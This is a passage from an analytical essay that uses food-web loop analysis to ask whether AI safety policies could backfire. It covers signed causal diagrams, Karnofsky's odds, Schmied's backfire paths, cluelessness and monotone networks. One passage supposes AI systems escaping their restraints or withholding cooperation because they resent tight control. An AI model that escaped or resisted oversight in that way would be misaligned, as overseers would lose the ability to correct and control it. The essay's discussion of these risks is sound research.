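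The risk index is harder to predict. Funding safety research changes it by (*e* + *ab* − 1 − *cd*)/D, which has two positive and two negative terms. Tightening regulation also gives two of each, and cutting compute gives one of each, so all three interventions get a weight of zero. Someone who knew only the signs could not say whether any of them reduces risk, even though the effects of two of them on both pace and safety research are certain.

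A weight of zero means only that counting gives no answer, not that the odds are even. If *d*, *e* and *f* were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the direct delay *d* would be larger than the product *ef* about three times out of four, because multiplying two fractions gives a smaller one. Cutting compute is a clearer case. Its two terms are −*a* and +*acf*, so it lowers the equally weighted index whenever *cf* is less than 1. Very rough estimates of *c* and *f* are therefore enough to predict the direction, which the signs alone could not.

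### How much rough estimates help

In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) used real and simulated food webs to test how accurate such estimates have to be. They found that with about 25 pairwise interactions, predictions became too indeterminate to rely on unless the interaction strengths were known accurately. A web of only nine species, each with about six feeding links, would exceed that number. The small AI model has only four connected pairs of variables, but a diagram that included investors, chip makers, several governments and the public could easily have 25.

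The supplement *Calculating the weighted-predictions matrix of loop analysis* (Novak, 2011) gives results for 17 real food webs. The test assigns hypothetical strengths to the interactions in a web and treats the resulting net effects as the truth. It then counts how many of their directions someone would predict correctly without knowing the strengths. Using signs alone, loop analysis got between 50% and 60% right. In ten of the 17 webs, it did no better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

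The number of links is only a rough guide to how hard a web is to predict. Canton Creek, with 696 links, had the best score, while a grassland web with 97 links scored 50%. The arrangement of the links also matters, so 25 links should not be treated as a sharp limit.

Even poor estimates of interaction strengths gave better predictions on average than signs alone, which is the most useful result for decision-makers. But estimates within a factor of ten predicted badly in largely the same webs as signs alone did.

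These percentages also depend on what is being predicted. According to *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths*, small errors in a community matrix can produce large errors in the predicted responses of individual species, but order-of-magnitude estimates are enough to predict whether the whole community is stable. It may similarly be easier to predict whether competition between AI labs will get out of control than whether a particular grant programme will speed it up.

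### One wrong number in a web of four species

Koslicki and Novak's food web, described earlier, shows how an error in a single link reverses a direction. An error of −0.04 in the benefit that species 4 gets from eating species 2 reverses two net effects:

| Net effect | Benefit of 0.045 | Benefit of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 on itself | −12.05 | +0.68 |
| Species 3 on species 4 | −0.12 | +0.77 |

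In the second reversal, species 3 is food for species 4 but also competes with it for species 2. Loop analysis gives the food route a size of 0.01036 and the competition route a size of 0.01067. The competition route is 3% larger, so adding species 3 makes species 4 slightly scarcer. A fall in the benefit from 0.045 to 0.0437 is enough to reverse the result, and no field ecologist could measure a feeding link that precisely.

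The first reversal disappears only with a much bigger error, when the benefit falls to about 0.013. Above that level, species 2, 3 and 4 could not settle at a steady state if species 1 were held constant. Adding more of species 1 can then reduce its numbers, for the same reason that a push for stricter rules led to fewer rules in the small AI model when labs and compute would have kept growing without regulation.

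Koslicki and Novak derive a general condition for such reversals. Suppose an analyst has misjudged the direct effect of species *l* on species *k* by an error *ε*, and wants to know how species *i* responds to a press on species *j*. In terms of net effects, the corrected answer is:

new effect of *j* on *i* = old effect of *j* on *i* + *ε* × (effect of *j* on *l*) × (effect of *k* on *i*) / (1 − *ε* × (effect of *k* on *l*))

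The correction traces the effect of the error through the network. The press on *j* changes *l*, which changes *k* through the misjudged link, and the change in *k* affects *i*. The denominator accounts for feedback from *k* to *l* and back through the same link. The direction reverses exactly when the correction has the opposite sign to the old effect and is larger in magnitude.

For the effect of species 3 on species 4, the figures are as follows. Adding species 3 lowers species 2 by 10.49. Since species 4 depends on species 2 less than the analyst thought, by 0.04, this loss costs it 0.42 less growth. Each unit of extra growth raises species 4 by 9.72, which makes 4.08. Dividing by 1 + 0.04 × 89.81, or 4.59, leaves a correction of 0.89, and adding this to −0.12 gives +0.77. (The 89.81 is the net effect of species 4 on species 2. It is positive although species 4 eats species 2, as Yodzis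 warned could happen.)

The formula works for the AI model too. Raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 is an error of 0.4 in the link from safety research to pace. The formula then gives a correction of 0.418 to the effect of regulation on pace, which changes that effect from −0.154 to +0.264, as in the earlier table. An analyst with a complete model can run the same check on every link to see which errors would change the advice, but this requires a full set of estimated strengths, which no one has for AI.

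Small effects change sign most easily, because almost any correction is larger than the effect itself. The effect of species 3 on species 4 was initially close to zero, so getting its sign wrong then would have mattered little. The effect of species 1 on itself was a hundred times larger and kept its sign through most of the error.

When Koslicki and Novak varied the strength of one link in this web at a time, within limits that kept the system stable, about 7% of the predicted directions were wrong on average. When they varied every link at once, at least one prediction was wrong in about 37% of cases. A single prediction is therefore much more reliable than the full set. If species 4 ate only species 3, the four species would form a simple chain, and no error in the link strengths could reverse any net effect.

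### What carries over to AI

The same formula for net effects applies to fish communities and to networks of companies, suppliers and regulators, provided that the system has a stable steady state and the press is small. If an AI policy affects its target through opposing routes of similar strength, the direction of the policy's effect is as hard to predict as the direction of a press's effect in a lake's food web.

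The frequencies do not carry over so easily. The 40% of predators that benefit their prey and the scores of 50% to 60% for signs alone come from food webs, in which nearly every link helps one species and hurts the other. Kazutaka Kawatsu uses the mathematics of large random matrices and finds that indeterminacy is common in food webs controlled by their predators but unlikely in large communities of competitors or of species that help each other. Even in food webs, Iles and Novak find that having more links makes directions easier to predict when body size governs how strongly species interact.

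AI development contains both kinds of relationship. Pace and compute increase each other, like two species that benefit from each other's presence. Pace and regulation are more like prey and predator, because faster progress leads to more regulation, which slows progress. Kawatsu also finds that predictable and unpredictable presses can coexist in one community, and they do in the small AI model. A push on compute changed all four variables in directions that were certain, while the directions of all the effects of a push on regulation were uncertain. Predictability in this model therefore depends on which variable is pushed, and it can't be inferred from the food-web results or from the effects of pushing another variable.

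Prediction is harder in AI in one respect. Yodzis could assume that a predator's direct effect on its prey is negative, but nobody can be sure that safety research speeds the labs up, because its demand for compute might slow them down. If the sign of *e* is unknown, the effect of safety funding on pace is no longer certain, even though its weight in the table is 1.

The food-web results are a reason to look for ways a particular AI policy could both help and harm, and to compare their strengths, before trusting the obvious prediction. They are not evidence that the policy will backfire. A critic who claims it will would have to identify a specific way it could do so and give some reason to think that effect is stronger than the ways the policy helps.

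## The view that much AI safety work could as easily harm as help

Some of the people most worried that interventions could backfire work on AI safety themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was working at Anthropic when the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him in October 2025 for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that for people who hope to improve the long-run future through AI work, the odds of helping rather than harming are "worse than 51/49".

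### Karnofsky's odds

Karnofsky made the remark while discussing sabotage. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether protecting AI models from sabotage could do harm, since a country may hold back from a military AI race if it fears that a rival has tampered with its models. Karnofsky agreed that it could, but thought frightened countries might race ahead anyway. He said almost anything in AI could have unintended side effects.

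Wiblin then asked about narrow, well-defined projects. Karnofsky gave the example of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He said it might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or convince them that they have solved the problem when they haven't. Wiblin suggested that over the next 20 to 50 years, work on security or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) might have 60/40 odds of helping rather than harming. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope gets smaller, but that most people go into AI hoping for a much larger impact.

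By "worse than 51/49" he meant only slightly better than even. He put the figure at "50+ε%", where ε is a small positive number, and still called AI safety a great cause to work in. The 60/40 odds also cover only work that makes a difference, and Wiblin thought it overwhelmingly likely that any given piece of work makes no difference. If so, the chance of harm is far below the 49% that *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026) attributes to Karnofsky.

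Most of his doubt comes from the size of the goal. He said that even malaria nets are close to 50/50 on whether they help or harm when judged by their effects on all future generations. But he also thinks almost any aim in AI has a coalition working for the opposite, a problem that global health mostly lacks because nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases.

These odds are for one person's project. Wiblin objected that doubling all AI safety work would surely have more than a 51% chance of helping, and Karnofsky agreed, because errors in different directions average out. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of adding one unit of good and a 49% chance of removing one. The total has a 58% chance of being positive with 101 independent projects and about a 98% chance with 10,001.

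But projects that rest on the same mistaken assumption fail together. If the outcomes of any two projects have a correlation of just 0.01, and the shared influence follows a bell curve, the chance that their total effect is positive levels off at about 58% as projects are added. So Karnofsky's argument for the field as a whole requires the projects to be almost independent, which seems unlikely when many of them have the same funders and the same theory of where the danger lies.

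Whether a project is worth doing depends on how much it could help or harm, as well as on the odds of each. A project with a 60% chance of gaining one unit and a 40% chance of losing two has an average loss of 0.2 units, while one with a 51% chance of gaining one unit and a 49% chance of losing one has an average gain of 0.02.

### How safety work could backfire

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Elias Schmied, 2026) collects the risks that Schmied personally takes seriously. The table shows the main ones as routes through a signed graph. The signs along each route multiply to a plus, which means more risk. The conditions in the last column are not from Schmied's list.

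| Backfire path | Route | When it outweighs the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster capabilities | Safety research +→ usefulness of models +→ pace +→ risk | It costs safety researchers more time than it saves them |
| False reassurance | Safety measure +→ confidence −→ caution −→ risk | Extra exposure to the danger outweighs the added protection |
| Political polarisation | Campaign +→ opposition −→ regulation −→ risk | The opponents it creates matter more than the supporters it wins |
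| Concentration of power | Strict controls −→ number of developers −→ risk of a power grab | The added risk of a power grab exceeds the reduction in other risks |
| Diffusion of power | Wider access +→ people able to misuse AI +→ risk | The added risk of misuse exceeds the reduction in the risk of a power grab |
| Adversarial relations | Tighter control −→ AI systems' cooperation −→ risk | Lost cooperation matters more than the restraint achieved |

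The first path is the link *e* in the small AI model, which reversed the effect of safety funding at 0.8. Schmied notes that people now raise this worry about interpretability and tests of what models can do, as they once did about training on human feedback. To state the condition in terms of time, suppose researchers need ten more years of safety work and dangerous systems will arrive in eight, leaving a gap of two years. A project that saves one year of work but brings those systems forward by six months narrows the gap to 1.5 years. If it brings them forward by 18 months, the gap widens to 2.5 years.

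Faster progress may also set safety research back by more than the lost months. Safety researchers increasingly use AI systems in their work, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, they have each generation of systems for only half as long before the next one replaces it.

The software engineer Wei Dai describes a related danger in a post excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of recent arguments about backfire. Some safety problems are easy for company leaders and officials to understand, so they will probably delay a release until someone solves them. Leaders may release a system without noticing other, more obscure problems. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. This argument doesn't apply to a company that would have released the system with the obvious problem unsolved.

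False reassurance is a familiar worry in other fields. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 2004 finding by Hagel and Meeuwisse that helmet mandates in youth ice hockey went along with more aggressive play. People who feel safer take more risks, until the danger feels as large as before. Papers that present AI safety methods sometimes acknowledge this possibility too. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a method for training safer reasoning models, warns that the method could give users a false sense of security and so reduce human oversight.

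The better a measure works, the more complacency it takes to cancel its benefit. If a measure halves the risk of each use, people must more than double their use before total risk rises. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, an increase in use of about 11% cancels the benefit. The worst case is a weak measure that people overrate. Suppose they believe it has halved the risk when it has cut it by 20%, and they double their use in response. Total risk is then 1.6 times what it was. The hockey finding supports the first step in this argument, that protection leads to bolder behaviour, but it doesn't show that the helmets increased injuries overall.

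Polarisation depends on which people a campaign persuades, as well as how many. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes. A campaign could therefore raise public support for AI rules and still stop them from passing, if it won over people in a party that already supported the rules and drove away the other party. Karnofsky mentions a smaller-scale example, in which a good safety researcher annoys one important person. Neither he nor Schmied offers a measurement of how often this happens.

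Neither side of the dispute over power is obviously safe. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, says in an interview quoted in *Quotes* that a few developers are easier to coordinate and regulate than many, but that leaving a very powerful technology to a small group has turned out badly in the past. Wiblin replied that equally well-informed people put the chance of catastrophically losing control of AI at between one in 1,000 and one in two.

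That range is wide enough to reverse a policy's estimated effect. A policy might halve the chance of losing control but add two percentage points to the chance that some group seizes power. If the two outcomes are equally bad, someone who puts the initial chance of losing control at one in two would expect the policy to lower total risk by 23 points, while someone who puts it at one in 1,000 would expect a rise of almost two points. The policy breaks even when the initial chance of losing control is 4%.

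Values also affect this comparison. Schmied thinks a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, and Karnofsky gives the reason that humans might be more likely to inflict suffering deliberately. If a human takeover were three times as bad as an AI takeover, the break-even point would rise from 4% to 12%. Schmied adds that AI systems may matter morally, which would make harsh methods of controlling them worse.

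The last path in the table starts from such methods. Schmied suggests that if advanced AI systems behave somewhat like the humans whose writing they learned from, controlling them tightly might make them resentful or less mentally healthy. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) raises a similar concern about states in a model that function like doing well or badly, whether or not the model feels anything. Training a model to be more risk-averse could make it more desperate, anxious or complacent as a side effect, so the paper recommends testing for this. The path would matter most for systems that can escape their restraints and whose behaviour towards people depends on how people treated them. Losing the goodwill of a system that cannot get around its restraints would do much less harm.

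Schmied left out several risks as unlikely to matter much, including that stories about AI doom in the training data make doom more likely and that failed predictions of disaster discredit the people who made them. Even considering the remaining risks, Schmied gives a "maybe 60%" chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but would readily change that number on new evidence. This doesn't contradict Karnofsky's lower figure, because Schmied is judging the whole field's record to date and Karnofsky is judging one person's effect on the entire future.

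A long list of ways safety work could backfire is weak evidence that it is likely to. Someone could also list unexpected benefits, and neither list would show how strong each effect is. Schmied's list does provide specific mechanisms to check a project against. For example, a study of flaws in one company's monitoring software, shared only with that company, would have little effect on polarisation or the number of developers, but could still make the company overconfident.

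### Effects that nobody has listed

When the links in a diagram are known but their strengths are not, better measurement can in principle show whether an intervention helps or harms. A deeper objection is that the diagram may leave out some effects altogether.

*Cluelessness*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, distinguishes two versions of this objection. Her example of the first, simple cluelessness, is helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and eventually which children are conceived. Everything those children do is then a consequence of the help. These effects are likely to dwarf the original kindness, and the actual effects won't cancel out, because if *n* effects each add or remove one unit at random, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of *n*.

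Yet Greaves thinks simple cluelessness doesn't undermine decisions. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out in the expected value of helping, which is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect an action to have large unintended benefits, others to expect large unintended harms, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is giving bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection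 Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and argues that the simple cases are a problem too.

The ways AI safety work could backfire are complex in Greaves's sense. The reasons to think interpretability research will catch dangerous behaviour differ in kind from the reasons to think it will speed up the labs. Unlike in the dictator example, swapping "do the research" for "don't do the research" doesn't turn one argument into the other.

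The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni made a broader argument in 2025, based on what he calls unawareness. People picture some possible outcomes too vaguely to say how good or bad they are, and haven't thought of others at all. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a forum post not to be confused with Greaves's paper, restates the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone it affects, anywhere and at any time, we need some reason to expect that a far better-informed version of ourselves would give it the higher expected value.
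2. If our picture of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason, and the two actions are incomparable.
3. Our picture of the consequences is in fact that vague, for any two actions.

It follows that concern for everyone's good never justifies choosing one action over another. DiGiovanni thinks that honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on adding up all consequences still matter and can guide people.

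Accounting for an effect that the small AI model omits can make an estimate range from helpful to harmful. With *e* at 0.5, funding safety research raises safety research by 1.23 and lowers the risk index by 0.46. Suppose each unit of safety research also adds *h* to the index through an effect the model omits. The funding then changes the index by −0.46 + 1.23*h*, so it is harmful when *h* exceeds 0.375. If we know only that *h* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the funding could change the index by anywhere from −1.08 to +0.15.

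### Whether unknown effects cancel out

One could respond by setting *h* to zero, on the grounds that if nobody knows whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall, they should cancel out in expectation, as they do for the old lady. DiGiovanni attributes versions of this reply to the philosopher William MacAskill and the AI researcher Nate Soares.

DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new effect should change our beliefs about the ones still undiscovered. If researchers find a new way that interpretability work speeds up the labs, more such harms may remain to be found. Or people looking for harms may have now found the main ones, while few have looked as hard for hidden benefits. Both readings are reasonable, and it would be a coincidence if they balanced exactly. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post *Cluelessness* replied that any information about the direction of the error is good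 news, because we can correct our estimate and act on it. DiGiovanni responded that the information gives us reasons to adjust the estimate in several directions, and their net effect is unclear.

He is right that effects whose direction we don't know won't necessarily balance out. But we can still tell that an action helps if we know a limit on how large those effects could be compared with its known benefit. For example, if *h* lies between −0.3 and 0.3, safety funding changes the index by between −0.83 and −0.09, which reduces risk across the whole range.

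Such a limit is plausible for only some projects. Fixing a fault in one company's monitoring software has a fairly short list of likely effects over the next five years. Its effect on all beings who will ever live, which is what DiGiovanni's argument concerns, has no obvious limit. The argument therefore weakens claims about the whole future much more than claims about whether a project will make accidents less frequent this decade.

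A related objection is that the argument would also apply to ordinary decisions, since people choose careers and governments choose tax rates without knowing all the consequences. Greaves raised this problem herself. Everyday choices meet all her conditions for complex cluelessness, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. DiGiovanni answers that two actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. This gives a usable test, but analysts have to apply it case by case. A narrow AI project passes for a given period if an analyst fills in the details in several reasonable ways and reaches the same conclusion each time about whether it helps or harms.

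### Judging near-term effects separately

Another reply, which philosophers call bracketing, is to accept the uncertainty but set aside the effects we cannot assess. If a project will probably prevent accidents in the next ten years, and we have no idea how it will affect the distant future, the near-term benefit is a reason to do it and the distant effects are no reason for or against it. DiGiovanni accepts that bracketing might work, but says it would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits over work justified by its effects on the far future.

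For AI safety, that may be a smaller change than it appears. Someone who expects a catastrophe within 20 years can support safety work for the sake of people alive today. Separating the near term makes the unknown effects smaller, but the known backfire paths still need weighing, because faster capabilities, complacency and a power grab could all happen within the same 20 years.

The verdict from bracketing also depends on which effects are set aside. Suppose an AI law clearly reduces accidents, clearly makes a power grab somewhat more likely, and has many other effects that nobody can assess. The law looks good if only the first effect is kept and bad if only the second is. Bracketing therefore needs a rule for grouping effects that doesn't depend on the answer someone wants, such as keeping every effect on people alive today.

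*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that one attempt at such a rule shared second place in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The competition drew 76 essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. According to *Results*, the three judges did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence about whether the critiques succeed, since DiGiovanni was one of the judges.

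### Doing nothing is also uncertain

Not intervening in AI development also has unknown consequences, because every way a project could backfire is a way in which not doing it might help or harm. DiGiovanni's conclusion applies to any pair of actions, including doing something and doing nothing, so using it to argue that safety researchers should stop misapplies it.

The reply defeats the case for stopping but gives no reason to continue. A commenter on *Cluelessness* tried to give one, arguing that we may as well carry on because if DiGiovanni is wrong, we should do whatever looked best before, and if he is right, concern for everyone's good gives us no reason to prefer anything else. Another commenter objected that DiGiovanni's argument also removes the reasons for thinking the original plan was best.

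The commenter's wager works for someone who has no other reason to prefer one option, but few people are in that position. A researcher who takes a large pay cut to work on AI safety has a personal reason to do something else, and so does a donor who could relieve suffering nearby. For them, whether the wager works depends on how much weight they give to the possibility that DiGiovanni is wrong, and on how they compare such different kinds of reasons, for which there is no agreed method.

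### Near 50%, or no probability at all

Karnofsky's "50+ε%" and DiGiovanni's incomparability can sound like two ways of expressing the same doubt. They lead to different decisions.

Suppose a project has a 50.5% chance of helping by one unit and a 49.5% chance of harming by one unit. Its expected value is 0.505 − 0.495 = +0.01, which is small but worth a great deal if a unit is millions of lives. A modest extra advantage also settles a close choice. For example, if the project is certain to provide another 0.05 by training a student, the total rises to +0.06.

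If the evidence instead supports only a range of probabilities, from 40% to 70%, the expected value runs from −0.2 to +0.4. Adding 0.05 moves the range to −0.15 to +0.45, which still spans zero, so the extra advantage doesn't settle whether the expected value is positive. DiGiovanni objects that choosing a single number, such as the midpoint, would be arbitrary.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing when there is a range of probabilities rather than a single one. On a permissive rule, an action is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so doing the project and skipping it are both acceptable. On a strict rule, an action is unacceptable if some alternative is better at any probability in the range, so neither option is acceptable. On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether each option is acceptable. Greaves finds this rule the most promising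 explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, but she leaves open whether a rational person should instead settle on a single probability.

Refusing to settle on one can leave someone worse off. A person who cannot compare projects A and B might also accept B in place of a slightly better version of A. They could then trade the better version of A for B, and B for the ordinary version of A, ending up with something worse than they started with. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people must judge each choice without regard to their earlier ones, when someone who remembers the first trade can refuse the second.

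Other critics argue that our intuitions about what helps are at least slightly better than chance, which would support Karnofsky's position. DiGiovanni says we have no direct evidence of this for effects on the whole future, since nobody can check forecasts about them. We have more hope of checking near-term forecasts, so a probability for a narrow project has a better basis than one for the whole future.

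The difference also affects what to do next. If the odds are slightly better than even, it makes sense to fund many projects that don't depend on the same assumptions, and to keep looking for considerations that might shift the odds. If there is no determinate probability, funding more projects doesn't help, because it makes a good overall result more likely only when each project is more likely to help than harm. It would be more useful to find projects whose unknown effects are clearly limited, or to save resources until the situation is clearer, although DiGiovanni doubts that saving avoids the problem.

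Karnofsky thinks his odds of helping are slightly better than even, and he was still working on AI safety when he gave the interview. Jesse Clifton, who judged the critiques competition with DiGiovanni, stepped down in 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* describes Clifton's reasons as similar to Karnofsky's doubts.

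## The view that structure and a few strong links can settle the direction

Karnofsky and DiGiovanni doubt that anyone can foresee all the effects of an AI project. Other researchers are more hopeful, but they start from an easier problem, in which the causal diagram is right and only the strengths of its links are uncertain. In some diagrams, knowing whether each link is positive or negative is enough to determine the direction of every net effect. In others, a few links are so much stronger than the rest that large errors in the weak ones have little effect on the result.

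### Diagrams whose signs fix every net effect

Take a diagram in which every arrow between two different variables is a plus, and give each variable a self-damping of 1. If N is the table of those arrows, the net effects are:

−A⁻¹ = I + N + N² + N³ + …

Here I stands for the push itself, N for its effect through one link, N² for its effect through two links in a row, and so on. None of the terms contains a minus sign, so the effects can't cancel and no net effect can be negative. If the system is stable, the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite.

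Giordano and Altafini extend this result to some diagrams with minus signs by replacing variables with their opposites. Each replacement reverses the sign of every arrow into or out of that variable. If some set of replacements makes every arrow positive, the system is monotone, and the signs of its arrows determine the signs of all its net effects.

Suppose that the pace of progress and the amount of compute increase each other, that a faster pace makes labs less cautious, and that caution slows the pace. Two of these four links are negative. If we measure haste instead of caution, all four are positive, because a faster pace increases haste and haste increases the pace. More caution means less haste, so a lasting push for caution lowers both pace and compute, however strong the links are, as long as the system stays stable.

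The variables in a monotone system always split into two camps. Each variable helps others in its own camp and hinders those in the other, so increasing one can only raise its own camp and lower the other.

The small AI model doesn't split like this, because progress increases regulation and regulation slows progress. If we measure laxity instead of regulation, progress reduces laxity and laxity speeds up progress, so one effect is still positive and the other negative. A single pair like this is enough to stop a system from being monotone. Predators and their prey have the same relationship, so almost no food web is monotone.

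### Conflicting paths that form no loop

Giordano and Altafini also give a shortcut, which is to follow the arrows around each loop and count the minuses, ignoring self-damping. In a strongly connected graph, where the arrows lead from any variable to any other, the system is monotone if every loop has an even number of minuses. In other graphs, this test can miss a conflict.

For example, if legislators stopped reacting to AI progress, *c* would be zero in the small model. The only remaining loop, between pace and compute, would have no negative links, so the model would pass. But regulation would still slow the labs directly and speed them up through safety research. Its effect on pace would be (*ef* − *d*)/(1 − *ab*), which can have either sign. The licensing sketch has the same problem, even though it has no loops between its variables.

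*Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)* (Sontag, 2018) describes a test that catches these cases because it ignores the direction of the arrows. Every closed circuit must contain an even number of minuses, including circuits that run against some arrows. In the small model, the circuit from regulation to safety research, on to pace, and back to regulation against the delay arrow has one minus, so the model fails the test. A computer can run the test quickly on a large diagram by giving one variable a plus, working outwards from there, and stopping if any variable needs to be both plus and minus.

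The conflict disappears if safety research slows the labs, which it might do by competing with them for compute. Both routes from regulation to pace are then negative, and stricter rules lower pace in any stable version of the model, even with *c* restored. Someone who wants to know whether regulation slows AI could therefore learn more from finding the sign of *e* than from measuring several other links precisely.

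Many systems fail the test only narrowly. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (Sontag, 2025) measures how far a network is from passing by counting the links one would have to delete. A network of 690 yeast genes with 1,082 links needs only 41 deletions, or about 4%, while random networks with the same numbers of genes, links and negative links need about 137. The small AI model needs one deletion out of six, but the link to delete is *d*, through which regulation slows the labs, and that effect is why many people want regulation. Sontag also acknowledges that no one has proved that nearly monotone systems respond in nearly predictable ways.

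Strong links can override a minus sign. When *e* is 0.9 in the small model, all sixteen net effects among the four variables are positive, including the effect of regulation on pace, even though *d* still has a minus sign.

In larger networks, structure and a few strong links can settle the direction only if some links are much stronger than others. Giordano and Altafini studied a network of 110 species on the shore of Tatoosh Island, in Washington State, with 3,096 links, about two-thirds of them negative. After leaving out one falcon species, they could divide the rest into two groups in a great many ways. But the net effects matched a division only when the links that fitted it were on average at least eight times as strong as those that didn't. Even at fifteen times, only about 4% of the sampled networks matched completely.

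### Why some effects are certain in systems that fail the test

A system can fail the test and still have some net effects with fixed signs. Loop analysis multiplies each route by the feedback among the variables that the route leaves out. In a stable system, a net effect therefore has a fixed sign if all its routes have the same sign and the variables left out of each route would be stable on their own.

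The effect of compute on pace meets both conditions. The only arrow out of compute goes to pace, so there is one route between them. That route doesn't pass through regulation or safety research, and those two can't drive each other up because the link between them runs one way. Cutting compute therefore lowers pace whatever the six strengths are, as long as the whole system is stable.

That certainty holds only for the diagram as drawn, and a missing link could reverse the result. Suppose new data centres also lead to tighter regulation because residents object to them, and let *k* be the strength of that link. Cutting compute would then relax regulation, which could speed the labs up. The cut would raise pace if *k*(*d* − *ef*) were larger than *a*. With the earlier numbers and *e* at 0.5, *k* would have to exceed 8. This is implausibly strong, because 1% more compute would have to tighten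 regulation by more than 8%.

Simple food chains are the best-known example of a system that isn't monotone but whose net effects have fixed directions. Koslicki and Novak prove that in a chain where each species eats only the one below it, errors in the strengths of the links can't reverse a net effect unless they also change the sign of a link. In a four-species chain, steadily adding the top predator, species 4, always lowers species 3, raises species 2 and lowers species 1.

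Only one route connects any two species in such a chain. The species outside that route form shorter food chains, which are stable because more prey leads to more predators, and more predators lead to less prey. The whole chain is stable for the same reason, however strong the interactions are, so its stability doesn't have to be assumed. Stability does have to be assumed for monotone systems, because all their loops amplify changes and only self-damping keeps those changes from growing.

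The sizes of the effects in a food chain are much less certain than their directions. Koslicki and Novak let one link at a time grow without limit and added up the resulting changes in all the net effects. The total change averaged about 3.5 times the original total in the chain, compared with 1.6 times in the web where species 4 also eats species 2, even though the directions were more reliable in the chain.

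A chain guarantees the result only if each pair of neighbours is also like predator and prey. When *e* is zero in the small AI model, compute, pace and regulation form a chain, but compute and pace increase each other. In the earlier example where campaigning for stricter rules led to looser ones, *ab* was above 1, so compute and pace would have run away on their own. The path from regulation to itself leaves out those two variables, so their instability could reverse regulation's effect on itself.

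### Checking a whole range of strengths at once

When the signs of the links don't determine the direction of the net effect, an analyst may still know a range for each link's strength. Giordano and Altafini's vertex algorithm checks whether the net effect keeps the same sign everywhere within those ranges. It only has to check the cases in which each strength is at the top or bottom of its range.

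Checking the corners is enough because the numerator of a net effect changes in a straight line when one strength varies and the others stay fixed. Its highest and lowest values then come at the two ends of that strength's range. Since this holds for every strength, the overall highest and lowest values are at corners. If the numerator is positive at every corner, it is positive throughout. The corners also give the largest and smallest possible size of the effect.

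In the small AI model, funding safety research lowers the equally weighted risk index even when six link strengths are uncertain. The strength *a* ranges from 0.5 to 1, which covers both published treatments of compute. The others range from 0.4 to 0.6 for *b* and *c*, 0.3 to 0.5 for *d*, 0 to 0.3 for *e*, and 0.5 to 0.7 for *f*. Setting each strength to its minimum or maximum gives 64 combinations. The funding lowers the index by 0.48 to 1.00 in all 64, so it also lowers the index for every combination in between. The system is stable throughout these ranges.

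If *e* could be as high as 0.6, the index would rise at four of the 64 corners, by as much as 0.23, and the algorithm would report the direction as indeterminate. The corners are the extreme cases, and the algorithm doesn't estimate how likely they are, so four in 64 isn't the probability of harm. Giordano and Altafini suggest using Koslicki and Novak's probability formulas for indeterminate cases.

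Each additional uncertain link doubles the number of corners. A diagram with 25 uncertain links has about 34 million, which a computer can handle. A diagram with 22 variables and three uncertain links per variable has more than 70 billion billion, so an analyst would have to narrow the problem first.

The next table uses the same idea to show how accurate the estimates need to be. It sets *e* to 0.5 and keeps the other strengths from the earlier example. Each entry is the largest factor by which all six estimates could be wrong at once, in the worst combination, without reversing the direction. The entries exclude errors that change the sign of a link or make the system unstable.

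| Sustained push | Pace | Risk index |
|---|---|---|
| Cut compute | Any factor | 1.83 |
| Tighten regulation | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Fund safety research | Any factor | 1.18 |

An analyst whose estimates were all within 80% of the truth could safely predict that cutting compute lowers the index. To predict that regulation slows the labs, the analyst would need estimates within about 10%, which nobody has for AI. All three interventions act on the same four variables, but predicting their effects requires very different levels of accuracy, so it makes little sense to ask how predictable the system is as a whole.

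### Why well-connected food webs can be easier to predict

The studies that made food webs look unpredictable mostly drew the strength of each link from a fixed range, regardless of species. In nature, body size limits how fast an animal grows and how much it eats. Iles and Novak simulated 5,000 food webs in which body size governed the links, and found that this changes how predictable the webs are.

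The webs started with 10 to 60 species, and their connectance, the share of possible feeding links that exist, ranged from 5% to 35%. Iles and Novak ran each simulation until the populations settled, and used only webs in which at least 80% of the species survived. They treated the net effects in each web as the truth. Then they added random errors of up to a factor of ten to every link's strength, and counted how many net effects still had the right direction.

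Larger webs and larger errors made the predictions worse, as in earlier studies. But among webs of similar size, those with more connections were easier to predict, and the advantage was greatest in the large webs. This is surprising, because more connections mean more indirect routes.

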